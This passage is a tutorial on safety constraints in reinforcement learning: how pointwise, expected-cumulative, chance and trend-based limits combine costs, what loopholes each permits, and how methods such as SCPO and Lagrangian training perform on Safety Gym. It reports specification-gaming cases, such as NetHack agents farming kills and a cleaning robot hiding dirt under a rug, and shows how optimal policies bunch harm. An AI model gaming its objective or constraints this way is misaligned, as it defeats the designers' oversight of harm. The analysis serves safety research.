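# Pointwise, cumulative and trend-based safety constraints and the loopholes each permits

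## How a safety constraint turns many moments into one verdict

Reinforcement learning is a method of training software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for each action, and changes its behaviour to score higher. A safety constraint also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm under a limit. Designers need such limits when unsafe behaviour can raise the score, as with a self-driving car that arrives sooner if it follows other cars too closely.

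Harm happens at particular moments, but a safety constraint is used to pass or fail a whole stretch of behaviour. Whoever writes the constraint must therefore choose a rule that reduces a series of readings to one number. The rule can use the worst reading, the sum of the readings, or their trend. The same behaviour can break one rule and satisfy another, so the choice determines how much harm, and what kind, is still allowed.

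### States, rewards and costs

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position and speed, and the agent picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode, or trajectory, is one run from a starting state to an end. Because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, one policy can produce very different episodes.

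The reward is the number the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. Many versions of the model multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost, which is a number the designer attaches to each step to record harm. The cost is zero for a harmless step and positive for a harmful one. The agent still maximises reward, but only among policies that keep the cost within a limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard problem in the following form, where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, d is the cost limit, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy can produce.

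maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and reward and cost can have different discount factors. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller pursuing several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

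A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward instead of using a constraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a 100-point penalty for collisions, where the agent may still collide if it expects to gain more than 100 points elsewhere. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training starts. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A constraint lets the designer state the requirement directly, which is one reason they proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's common formalism.

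### Combining over time and over chance

Defining any safety constraint involves two separate choices. The first is how to combine the costs incurred over time in a single episode into one number. The second is how to combine the numbers from many possible episodes, which differ by chance, into one verdict.

To combine safety measurements across time steps, the designer can take the maximum, so that a single bad step decides the result. A sum treats all steps alike, a discounted sum gives later steps less weight, and an average divides the sum by the number of steps. A difference compares a safety quantity with its value a moment ago, so it shows only whether safety is getting worse. The right choice depends on the harm, and a drone may need several at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists collision avoidance, which applies in every state; communication delay, which engineers may measure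 over a window of time; and battery reserve, which may apply to the whole mission. Robot arms have torque limits at every step because, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, exceeding one even once can ruin the hardware.

The most common way to account for chance is to limit the mean across episodes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee as only statistical, since single violations remain possible as long as the average over many episodes stays low enough. A stricter choice is to limit the mean over the worst fraction q of episodes, such as the worst tenth, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The strictest choice requires the limit to hold with probability one, or "almost surely".

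*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations, most of which are pairings of these choices. The table classifies the five types that matter most here. In it, C is the total cost of one episode, discounted or not.

| Constraint | Over time | Over chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | maximum | probability one | cₜ ≤ d at every step of every episode |
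| Expected cumulative | sum or discounted sum | mean | E[C] ≤ d |
| Almost-sure cumulative | sum or discounted sum | probability one | C ≤ d in every episode |
| CVaR | usually the sum | mean of the worst share q | mean of C over the worst share q ≤ d |
| Trend-based | difference | varies; often the mean | a safety quantity may not rise |

"Trend-based" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. It covers Lyapunov methods from control theory, among others. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) describe these methods in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. The designer defines a function that estimates the potential for future violations, then requires that the policy never increase the function's expected value. The line between trend-based and pointwise constraints is not sharp. Wachi and colleagues relate Lyapunov functions to limits on single steps, which is reasonable because a ban on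 any increase is also a limit at every step, though the quantity it limits compares two moments.

### Four schedules with the same expected total

An example shows the differences. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each harmful step adds 1 to the total while every other step adds 0. The limit on the expected total is 25. Both the limit and the episode length come from Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues built. Four policies cause harm on different schedules.

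| Schedule | Harmful steps | Total cost of one episode | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | one in every 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Early | steps 0 to 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Late | steps 975 to 999 | 25 | 25 |
| Rare | all 1,000 in one episode out of 40, none in the rest | 1,000 or 0 | 25 |

For Spread, the sum is 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25. Early and Late each have 25 steps at a cost of 1, which also gives 25. For Rare, the expected sum is (1/40 × 1,000) + (39/40 × 0) = 25. Without discounting, all four have the same expected total and exactly meet a limit of 25 on that total.

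Other measures separate them, though seldom completely. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual metric does not show how costs accrue, and propose measuring the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. This average is 1 for Spread and 25 for Early and Late. It is also 25 for Rare, where one episode in 40 has a run of 1,000, so the measure detects bunching but does not distinguish Rare's catastrophic episode from the shorter runs in Early and Late.

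It also matters whether a limit at every step applies to the cost itself or to its average across episodes. One formulation in Wachi and colleagues limits the mean cost at each step, E[cₜ] ≤ d for every t. Under Rare, the mean cost of each step is 1/40, or 0.025, so a per-step limit of 0.025 holds throughout, even though every step is harmful in one episode out of 40. Spread breaks the same limit at 25 steps if its harmful steps fall in the same places in each episode, because the mean cost at those steps is 1. A limit below 1 that the cost itself must meet with probability one rules out all four schedules.

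An expected limit gives an agent a reason to randomise, so Rare is less contrived than it may look. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and get nothing, or move right and get a reward of 1 and a constraint signal of −1. An agent that starts on the right gets +1 for both. The average signal may not fall below zero. If three episodes in four start on the left, always moving breaks the constraint, and always staying earns an average reward of 1/4. The best policy moves at random in one out of three episodes that start on the left, and earns an average of 1/2.

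The coin flip can also have much higher stakes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that an optimal CMDP policy may mix infrequent catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly conservative behaviour. They tested a version of their agent in a simulated car task under a limit on the mean cost. The mean settled slightly below the limit, but single episodes often exceeded it, sometimes costing more than twice the limit. These overruns are far smaller than 1,000 against a limit of 25, but the mean hides them in the same way.

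### Loopholes, delay, cancellation and front-loading

A loophole is a way to satisfy a constraint while causing harm that the designer meant it to limit. Whether a schedule exploits a loophole depends on what harm the designer wants to limit. If each harmful step wears down a gear by the same amount, the total is the right thing to limit, and Spread, Early and Late are equally bad. If each harmful step is a dose of a toxic drug, 25 doses in a row may kill a patient who would survive the same doses spread out. In that case, Early satisfies the limit on the total but still causes the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

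*Delay* moves harm to a time when it counts less. Suppose the constraint discounts later costs, although the designer considers late harm just as bad as early harm. An agent that switches from Early to Late still causes 25 harmful steps, but its recorded cost falls by an amount that depends on γ.

*Cancellation* offsets harm with good steps or good episodes. Within one episode, this requires a cost that can fall below zero. If an agent on the Early schedule later incurs a cost of −1 on each of 25 good steps, its total drops to 0, but the harm remains. Wachi and colleagues rule this out by assuming costs between 0 and 1, and note that their theoretical results depend on positive costs. However, the constraint function in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) ranges from −1 to 1. Across episodes, cancellation doesn't require negative costs, because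 the total is averaged over episodes. Under Rare, 39 clean episodes offset one that is harmful from beginning to end.

*Front-loading* means doing the harm early, before the constraint binds. For example, a trend-based rule might forbid any block of 40 steps from containing more harmful steps than the block before it. Early has 25 harmful steps in the first block and none afterwards. It satisfies the rule because the first block has no earlier block to compare it with, and its record even looks like an improvement. Late does the same amount of harm but breaks the rule in its final block.

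An agent can use a loophole without intending to hide anything. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and behaviour that uses a loophole often scores highly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour, many about agents that found an unintended route to reward. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, because the game score rewarded kills and the real goal was far away. Dharna and colleagues stress that the agents did not know that anyone objected.

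A case from the strategy game StarCraft II is closer to cancellation. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units and their shields, some of which regenerate. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then attack them again instead of destroying the units. A signed safety cost that credited every repair but missed some of the breakages would reward the same cycle of damage and repair.

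### What the cost leaves out

"Harm" here means what the designer cares about, and the cost is only a record of it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studies the gap between a measurement and its purpose in a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt, a bin, and a robot that can either carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's count alone, the agent's final policy covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covering, and for dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, with the same sensor score as before. Demonstrations of honest delivery, which made up half of each training batch, also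 contributed to this result. In an earlier version that lost its demonstrations partway through training, performance fell back towards that of the first agent.

Osei also proved that, in this grid, the sensor's gain over an episode equals the real deliveries plus the cost. A hard cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee deliveries of at least the sensor's gain minus K in every episode. If the cost is at most K only on average, the guarantee also holds only on average. The experiments used the penalty, not the cap. The proof works because Osei designed the grid and could assign a cost to both of its tricks. Designers of larger systems rarely have a complete list of the possible tricks.

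Ray and colleagues address a general objection to constrained reinforcement learning that stems from this. A designer who can get the reward wrong can also get the cost wrong, so the constraint may just move the problem. They reply that people can train cost functions on human data, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjecture that a prohibition such as "do not physically strike a human" transfers between tasks better than a reward does. Both replies are sensible, but neither rules out harm that the cost function doesn't capture.

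The four schedules set that difficulty aside by giving every harmful step a cost of exactly 1, so the record is perfect. Even so, Late satisfies the constraint under discounting, Rare satisfies a limit on the mean, and Early satisfies a ban on rising harm. Better measurement would not stop them, because the fault is in how each constraint combines the costs.

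## Limits on every single step

A pointwise constraint avoids much of this trouble because it limits the cost of each step separately rather than the total. Wachi and colleagues define an almost-sure form and an expected form. In both, ξ is the limit on a single step, while d is the limit on a whole episode.

almost-sure form: P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 at every step t

expected form: E[cₜ] ≤ ξₜ at every step t

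The subscript in ξₜ means the limit can change over time, as a speed limit changes along a road. The limit in the almost-sure form can also change over time.

With a fixed limit, the almost-sure form can't be evaded by delaying a high-cost step, because a step above the limit violates the constraint whenever it occurs. Steps below the limit also can't offset one above it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) prevents such offsetting in its measure of violation, which adds up how far each state's cost exceeds the limit and counts every state below the limit as zero. One step 0.3 above the limit and three steps each 0.1 below it therefore give a violation of 0.3, whereas the signed differences would sum to 0.

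The expected form limits only the mean cost at each step. It is much weaker, so Rare can pass it. If costs have no ceiling, a limit of 0.01 on the mean allows a cost of 1,000 at any step with a probability of one in 100,000.

### Correcting actions and training policies

A filter can enforce a pointwise limit by changing unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built one to limit physical quantities such as the temperature in a data centre. They first train a neural network to estimate how strongly an action will change the quantity in the next step. The filter then picks the action closest to the agent's choice that keeps the predicted value within the limit.

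For example, suppose the quantity stands at 0.8, the limit is 1, and each unit of action adds 0.5. If the agent proposes an action of 1, the prediction is 1.3, so the filter reduces the action to 0.4 and the prediction falls to 1. The calculation takes three lines of code, provided that the proposed action would exceed no more than one limit at a time.

Dalal and colleagues report no violations during the agent's training in simulated tasks where an object had to keep clear of boundaries. That result does not cover the earlier data collection for the neural network, which used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each running until a time limit or a violation.

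The other approach is to train the policy to respect the limit. An episode of 1,000 steps has 1,000 limits, which is too many for ordinary methods. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with one limit on the expected value of the highest cost at any step in an episode. Its method, SCPO, tracks the highest cost so far and records only the increases. If the costs are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, and their sum is 0.5, the maximum. Because the maximum is now a sum, SCPO can adapt existing methods for limiting totals.

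Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on an extended version of Safety Gym. In one task, a simple robot had to reach a goal among four pillars, and each step in contact with a pillar added a cost of 1. They trained every method for 6 million steps with two random seeds, and set the cost limit to 0 for the safe methods. The table gives averages from the final round of training.

| Method | Total cost per episode | Reward per episode |
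|---|---|---|
| TRPO (no constraint) | 0.4281 | 2.60 |
| CPO (limits the expected total) | 0.5523 | 2.57 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian (adjusts a penalty during training) | 0.2786 | 2.60 |
| TRPO with the filter of Dalal and colleagues | 0.2548 | 2.54 |
| SCPO | 0.0064 | 2.54 |

SCPO's figure amounts to one step of contact in about 156 episodes, and its reward is slightly lower. When the limit is 0 and costs cannot be negative, a limit on the worst step allows exactly the same policies as a limit on the total. The gap therefore reflects how well each algorithm trains, not a stricter constraint. The results also come from only two seeds.

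The filter's results varied widely. For a swimming robot with one hazard to avoid, its cost per episode was 10.04, compared with 0.53 with no constraint. For a drone with one hazard, its cost was 0.0044, lower than SCPO's 0.0423. Zhao and colleagues attribute the filter's failures to its linear predictions, which become inaccurate when a robot's movements are highly nonlinear.

SCPO's guarantee also holds only on average. The expected maximum under Rare is 1/40 × 1 = 0.025, so Rare meets a limit of 0.025, while the other three schedules, whose maximum is always 1, do not. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations can still occur in deployment and recommend adding a separate safety monitor. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a successor method that instead limits a high-probability upper bound on the maximum.

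### Small harms that add up

In a test on a simulated humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step of all the methods, but its total cost per episode was higher than that of several others. Zhao and colleagues explain that the humanoid took more cautious routes around the hazards, so its episodes lasted longer.

Cost can build up even under a perfectly enforced pointwise limit. An agent that incurs a cost of 0.9ξ on each of 1,000 steps never breaks a limit of ξ, but its total is 900ξ. Over 10,000 steps the total is 9,000ξ, and it grows without bound if the episode never ends. If more reward comes with more cost, the best policy stays just under the limit all the time. This matters a great deal for a pollutant that accumulates in a lake, but not for torque, where a load below the limit does little damage.

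Lowering ξ is a clumsy remedy. A fixed limit would have to be 0.025 per step to guarantee a total of at most 25 over 1,000 steps. That would rule out even one step with a cost of 1, although the total leaves room for 25 of them. A limit that depends on how much of the total is left avoids this problem (see the section on budgets).

### States from which safety can still be kept

A filter that checks only the next step can also miss a crash that has become unavoidable. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v, or 40 metres from 20 m/s. If the car is going 20 m/s and an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, it has not hit anything and its cost is still 0, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

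A filter that checked a tenth of a second ahead would let the car keep its speed until the obstacle was about 2 metres away. Braking would then reduce the impact speed only to about 19.5 m/s, even though every earlier action had passed the check. An agent that is rewarded more for arriving early has an incentive to drive this way.

Dalal and colleagues note that actions can in general have long-term effects, and they restrict their method to physical systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is enough. They also leave a margin in the limits to allow for inertia. But the car needs a margin of 40 metres at 20 m/s and only 10 metres at 10 m/s, so any fixed margin is too short at high speed or longer than necessary at low speed.

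A better filter checks whether the next state is in the viability kernel, which *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines as the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure at all times with probability one. For the car, the kernel contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop.

Xiong and colleagues find the states outside this set by working backwards from the last step, H. Let U_H be the set of unsafe states. For each earlier step h, the rule is:

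U_h = U_{h+1}, plus every state in which each available action has some chance of leading into U_{h+1}

An action is safe at step h if none of its possible next states is in U_{h+1}. An agent in a state outside U_h always has such an action, because otherwise the rule would have put that state into U_h. If the agent takes a safe action, its next state is outside U_{h+1}, where the same argument applies. So an agent that starts outside U₁ and takes only safe actions never reaches an unsafe state. If it starts inside U₁, no policy can guarantee safety.

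This calculation requires a list of every state and every possible outcome, which is rarely practical for a robot. Engineers often check against one backup policy instead, such as "brake fully and stay put". *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines the recoverable set of a backup policy as the states from which that policy reaches a known safe region within a fixed time without leaving the safe set. The policy must also be able to stay in that region indefinitely. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a filter of this type keeps the system safe as long as it starts in a state that the backup policy can handle. The filter is more restrictive than necessary, because it also rejects states from which a better manoeuvre could have kept the system safe. Control barrier functions, covered in the section on the direction of change, are another way to make the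 check.

The safe region at the end is essential. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests only whether the agent can probably avoid failure for a fixed number of steps. If that period is too short, a state can pass the test even though failure is already unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 39 metres to spare will crash after about 3.4 seconds even under full braking, so a test that looks two seconds ahead would miss the crash.

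Filters of this kind also need a rule for an agent that has already left the set. In states where no action is safe, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues ignores safety costs and maximises reward. In the example with 30 metres to go, it would give the agent no reason to brake, even though braking would halve the crash speed. Ma and colleagues instead aim for the safest possible policy in such states, which seems clearly better when some crashes are worse than others.

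### Limiting the chance of any violation

If zero violations is too much to ask, a designer can allow a small probability of failure. A joint chance constraint applies this probability to the whole episode:

P(at least one unsafe step in the episode) ≤ δ

Limiting the chance of any violation across all steps is much stricter than applying the same limit to each step. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

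The joint constraint is hard to optimise directly because it depends on the whole history of the episode. A common shortcut relies on Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If Aₜ is the event that step t is unsafe, then:

P(A₀ or A₁ or … or A_H) ≤ P(A₀) + P(A₁) + … + P(A_H) = E[number of unsafe steps]

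The last equality holds because each unsafe step adds 1 to the count. Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ is therefore enough to satisfy the joint constraint, and standard methods for limiting expected totals can do this.

However, the shortcut can be far too strict, because an episode with 1,000 unsafe steps counts 1,000 times on the right and only once on the left. For Rare, the true probability of a violation is 0.025, but the bound is 25, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that such approximations are especially conservative over long episodes.

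*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) proposes a compromise that counts safe windows of several steps instead of single safe steps. A one-step window gives the Boole version, and a window as long as the episode gives the exact constraint. Longer windows approximate the exact constraint more closely but make training noisier. In six simulated tasks, intermediate windows balanced reward and safety better than either extreme.

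### Nothing left to lose

The gap between the two sides of Boole's inequality is also a loophole. The joint constraint limits only the probability that an episode contains any violation, so violations after the first in an episode don't count. With δ = 0.025, it permits Rare's 1,000 harmful steps in one episode out of 40, just as it permits a single harmful step in one episode out of 40.

Schmid and colleagues showed that the best policy makes use of this. It has to remember one extra bit, which is 1 while the episode has been safe and changes permanently to 0 at the first violation. Their method gives the agent a bonus if the bit is still 1 at the end. After a violation the agent can no longer earn the bonus, so it only tries to save on operating expenses such as fuel. The best policy may also choose at random between two fixed policies at the start of the episode, and Rare has the same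 structure. Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour potentially "controversial", because an agent may seek out a violation when all the safe options are expensive.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can either do nothing, which uses no fuel and is always unsafe, or act, which uses 1 unit of fuel and is safe half the time. The required probability of safety is 25%. The policy that meets this requirement with the least fuel flips a coin between the two options, which gives exactly 25% safety and uses 0.5 units on average. Always acting would double both numbers.

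One proposal is to minimise only the resources used in safe episodes, on the grounds that the fuel used by a crashed aircraft is irrelevant. In a simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and took a long, safe route the rest of the time. The new policy did not do this, and the average energy used on successful trips fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

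The new objective removes the incentive to fail but doesn't add one to be safer than required. In the small example, the coin flip and always acting score equally well. The objective also doesn't discourage further violations after the first, because nothing in an unsafe episode counts toward it. That is fine when the violation is a crash that ends the episode, but not when the agent can keep doing damage.

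Ending the episode at the first violation does not solve this either. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a limit on the probability of such a stop is the same as a joint chance constraint. *CaT* (2024), on walking robots, points out that an agent whose episodes always end at a violation never learns to recover from one. The paper instead makes the probability of ending the episode rise with the size of the violation, so the agent still gains from reducing the violation.

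### Humanoid and aerial robots

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The method adjusts each policy update to improve performance while satisfying the constraint. The paper proves that, with high probability, violations during training stay within a margin that depends on the agent's estimation errors.

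Their theory covers the joint chance constraint, but in practice it tended to stall learning, possibly because the agent gets only one yes-or-no signal per episode. They trained with a version of the Boole shortcut instead. In an episode of n steps, each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/n to a running total and each safe step subtracts δ/n. The final total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so keeping its mean at or below 0 limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ.

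They also found that training worked better with a discount factor below one, which weakens the guarantee because later violations count less. By their formula, a discount factor of 0.99 over the humanoid's 500-step episodes would raise the guaranteed limit on the probability of a violation from δ to about 30δ. A stricter version of the cost restores the original limit.

The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulation under limits on its posture, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres high while squatting. Over five seeds, it violated these limits in far fewer episodes than when trained with PPO, a standard algorithm without constraints, and earned similar rewards on the walking task. On the squatting task, it was also safer than when trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well, but only when the penalty was the right size, which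 varied greatly between tasks. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided moving obstacles.

These results are encouraging, but they do not confirm the method's guarantee. Mestres and colleagues state that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions, including the one about the number of trial episodes per update.

### When no policy can comply

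Strict limits usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, but they can also be impossible to meet. Suppose a drone flies in random gusts, and a gust of any strength is possible, however unlikely. Every action in every state then has some chance of causing a crash. In the backward calculation of Xiong and colleagues, all states join the unsafe set at the first step back from the end, so no policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint. The designer can either assume a maximum gust strength, so that the guarantee holds only if no gust exceeds it, or accept a failure probability of δ.

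Even a positive δ may not help if the task never ends. If the chance of a violation at every step is at least some p > 0, regardless of what happened earlier, the chance of completing n steps without a violation is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Schmid and colleagues give this as one reason engineers often limit the probability of a violation at each step in endless tasks, although such a limit allows any number of violations in the long run.

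Not knowing the environment causes a similar problem during training, because an agent cannot avoid a danger it has no way to predict. Zhao and colleagues describe hard pointwise safety during training as impossible without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues starts by assuming that every action is safe and learns from its mistakes. Its total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training leads to about twice the total violation. Xiong and colleagues also prove that, in general, no algorithm can do substantially better.

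## Limits on the expected total cost

A limit on the total cost catches the small harms that a pointwise limit lets through, because every harmful step counts towards it. Researchers usually limit the average total over many episodes, not the total of each one. For an episode that ends at step T, and without discounting, the condition is:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

The expected cumulative constraint limits the average total cost per episode. A policy with a total cost of 25 in every episode meets a limit of 25, and so does one with a total cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half. A common variant discounts later costs, which adds another loophole (see the section on delay).

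### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms for this constraint turn it into a penalty whose size changes during training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the agent for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost. The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the current penalty for one unit of cost.
2. Average the total costs of the latest episodes.
3. If the average is above d, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below d, lower λ in the same way, but never below zero.
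4. Return to step 1.

Step 3 as a formula, where η is a small step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average total cost − d))

Suppose the limit d is 25, the step size η is 0.01 and the latest episodes have an average cost of 60. The multiplier rises by 0.35, which lowers the agent's reward for each harmful step by another 0.35. If the average cost later drops to 20, the multiplier falls by 0.05. The multiplier stops changing when the average cost equals the limit, or when the multiplier reaches zero and the cost stays below the limit.

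The designer therefore chooses a limit and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm. This removes the need to guess the right penalty in advance, but it does not change how a penalty works. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, mention that the multiplier is usually interpreted as a price. In step 1 the multiplier is the same for every unit of cost, whether it is the first in an episode or the thousandth, and whether or not other episodes incurred any cost, so nothing in the method discourages an agent from bunching its harm.

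### Why this form dominates

Researchers limit the expected total cost mainly for practical reasons. A sum of costs has the same form as a sum of rewards, so an algorithm can estimate future cost with the same equations it uses for future reward. Once the Lagrange multiplier λ is fixed, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, where r is the original reward and c is the cost. The mean is also easy to estimate because every harmful step changes it, whereas a joint chance constraint gives only one yes-or-no signal per episode.

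Another advantage is that the agent needs no memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem from Altman's book showing that when the limit is on an expected sum, stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, do as well as policies that use the whole history. If the limit must hold in every episode, the agent does need memory, because it has to know how much cost it has already incurred.

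Limits on expected total cost are still standard in new work. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) apply them to agents that adapt to a new task using a record of their own attempts, without changing the neural network's parameters. They limit the expected cost of each episode separately, so low cost in a later episode cannot offset high cost in an earlier one. Each limit still applies to a mean over random outcomes. Separate multipliers for each episode made training unstable, so they use a single multiplier and apply it only to episodes whose expected cost exceeds the limit.

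### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Benchmarks have helped to entrench the expected total. The best known is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the source of the limit and episode length in the four schedules. A simulated robot, which can be a simple point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker, moves to successive goals, presses successive buttons or pushes a box to successive targets. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained difficulty levels, making 18 environments, and the layout changes randomly every episode.

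Five kinds of object can produce a cost: hazard zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving "gremlins" and buttons that the robot should not press. By default, the cost is 1 in a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues combined all the sources into one such signal for their experiments, so a robot that knocks a vase while standing in a hazard zone incurs the same cost as if it had done only one of these things.

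The suite supplies only the costs, and the user chooses the type of constraint and the limit. The usual limit of 25 allows unsafe interactions in 2.5% of the 1,000 steps, on average. Some researchers object to any limit above zero (see the section on the direction of change), but Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer.

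They report three numbers for each training run: average reward per episode, average total cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. The table gives their results over the 18 environments, with three random seeds each. They scaled the figures so that PPO, which ignores cost, scores 100%. "Excess" is how far the average total cost is above the limit.

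| Method | Reward | Excess | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% to 98% of the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO, which recalculates its penalty at each update, kept more reward but exceeded the limit by a wide margin, which surprised Ray and colleagues.

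None of the three numbers would distinguish the four schedules by cost, since all four have an excess of zero. An agent that followed any one of them throughout training would have a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate by arguing that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk, and the loopholes below depend on that assumption.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a later suite that includes tasks for several agents at once and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. It comes with a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The suite's velocity tasks attach a cost to running faster than a set speed. The limit of 25 carried over, and Eckel and colleagues use it in their experiments on the suite.

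### How often a compliant agent exceeds the limit

Because costs cannot be negative, a limit of d on the expected total cost also limits how often episodes can have high costs. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction d/k of episodes can reach a total of k. With a limit of 25, at most half of the episodes can cost 50 or more, and at most one in 40 can cost 1,000 or more. Rare reaches the second bound exactly.

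A limit on expected total cost does almost nothing to prevent episodes from going slightly over it. Suppose the limit is 25, and an agent incurs a cost of 26 in 25 out of every 26 episodes and no cost in the other. Its average cost is 25, so it complies, although about 96% of its episodes exceed the limit.

Castellano and colleagues give an example in which an optimal policy produces frequent overruns. The agent has two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1, causes 1 unit of damage and returns the agent to where it started. Going right ends the episode. The limit on expected total damage is c.

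A stationary policy goes left with the same probability p each time. The number of left moves before the first right move then has an average of p/(1 − p). Reward rises with every left move, so the best policy uses the whole allowance:

p/(1 − p) = c, which gives p = c/(1 + c)

For c = 5, the agent goes left with probability 5/6. An episode exceeds 5 units of damage, the number in the constraint, when the agent goes left at least six times in a row at the start. This has probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. About 13% of episodes exceed 10 units, and one in six causes no damage.

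Changing the limit c would not help much. When c is a whole number, the share of episodes with total damage above c is (c/(1 + c))^(c+1), which is 25% for c = 1, 36% for c = 25, and approaches 37% as c grows. In a second version, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The best policy then goes left more often, with probability c/(0.6 + c), and the total damage has the same distribution as before.

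The constraint also permits steadier behaviour. An agent that always goes left five times and then right earns the same average reward and never exceeds 5 units of cost. But that agent has to count its moves, and the limit does not favour it over an agent with the same expected cost. Most algorithms search only stationary policies, so they cannot find the steadier behaviour in this example.

### Harm in a few episodes or starting states

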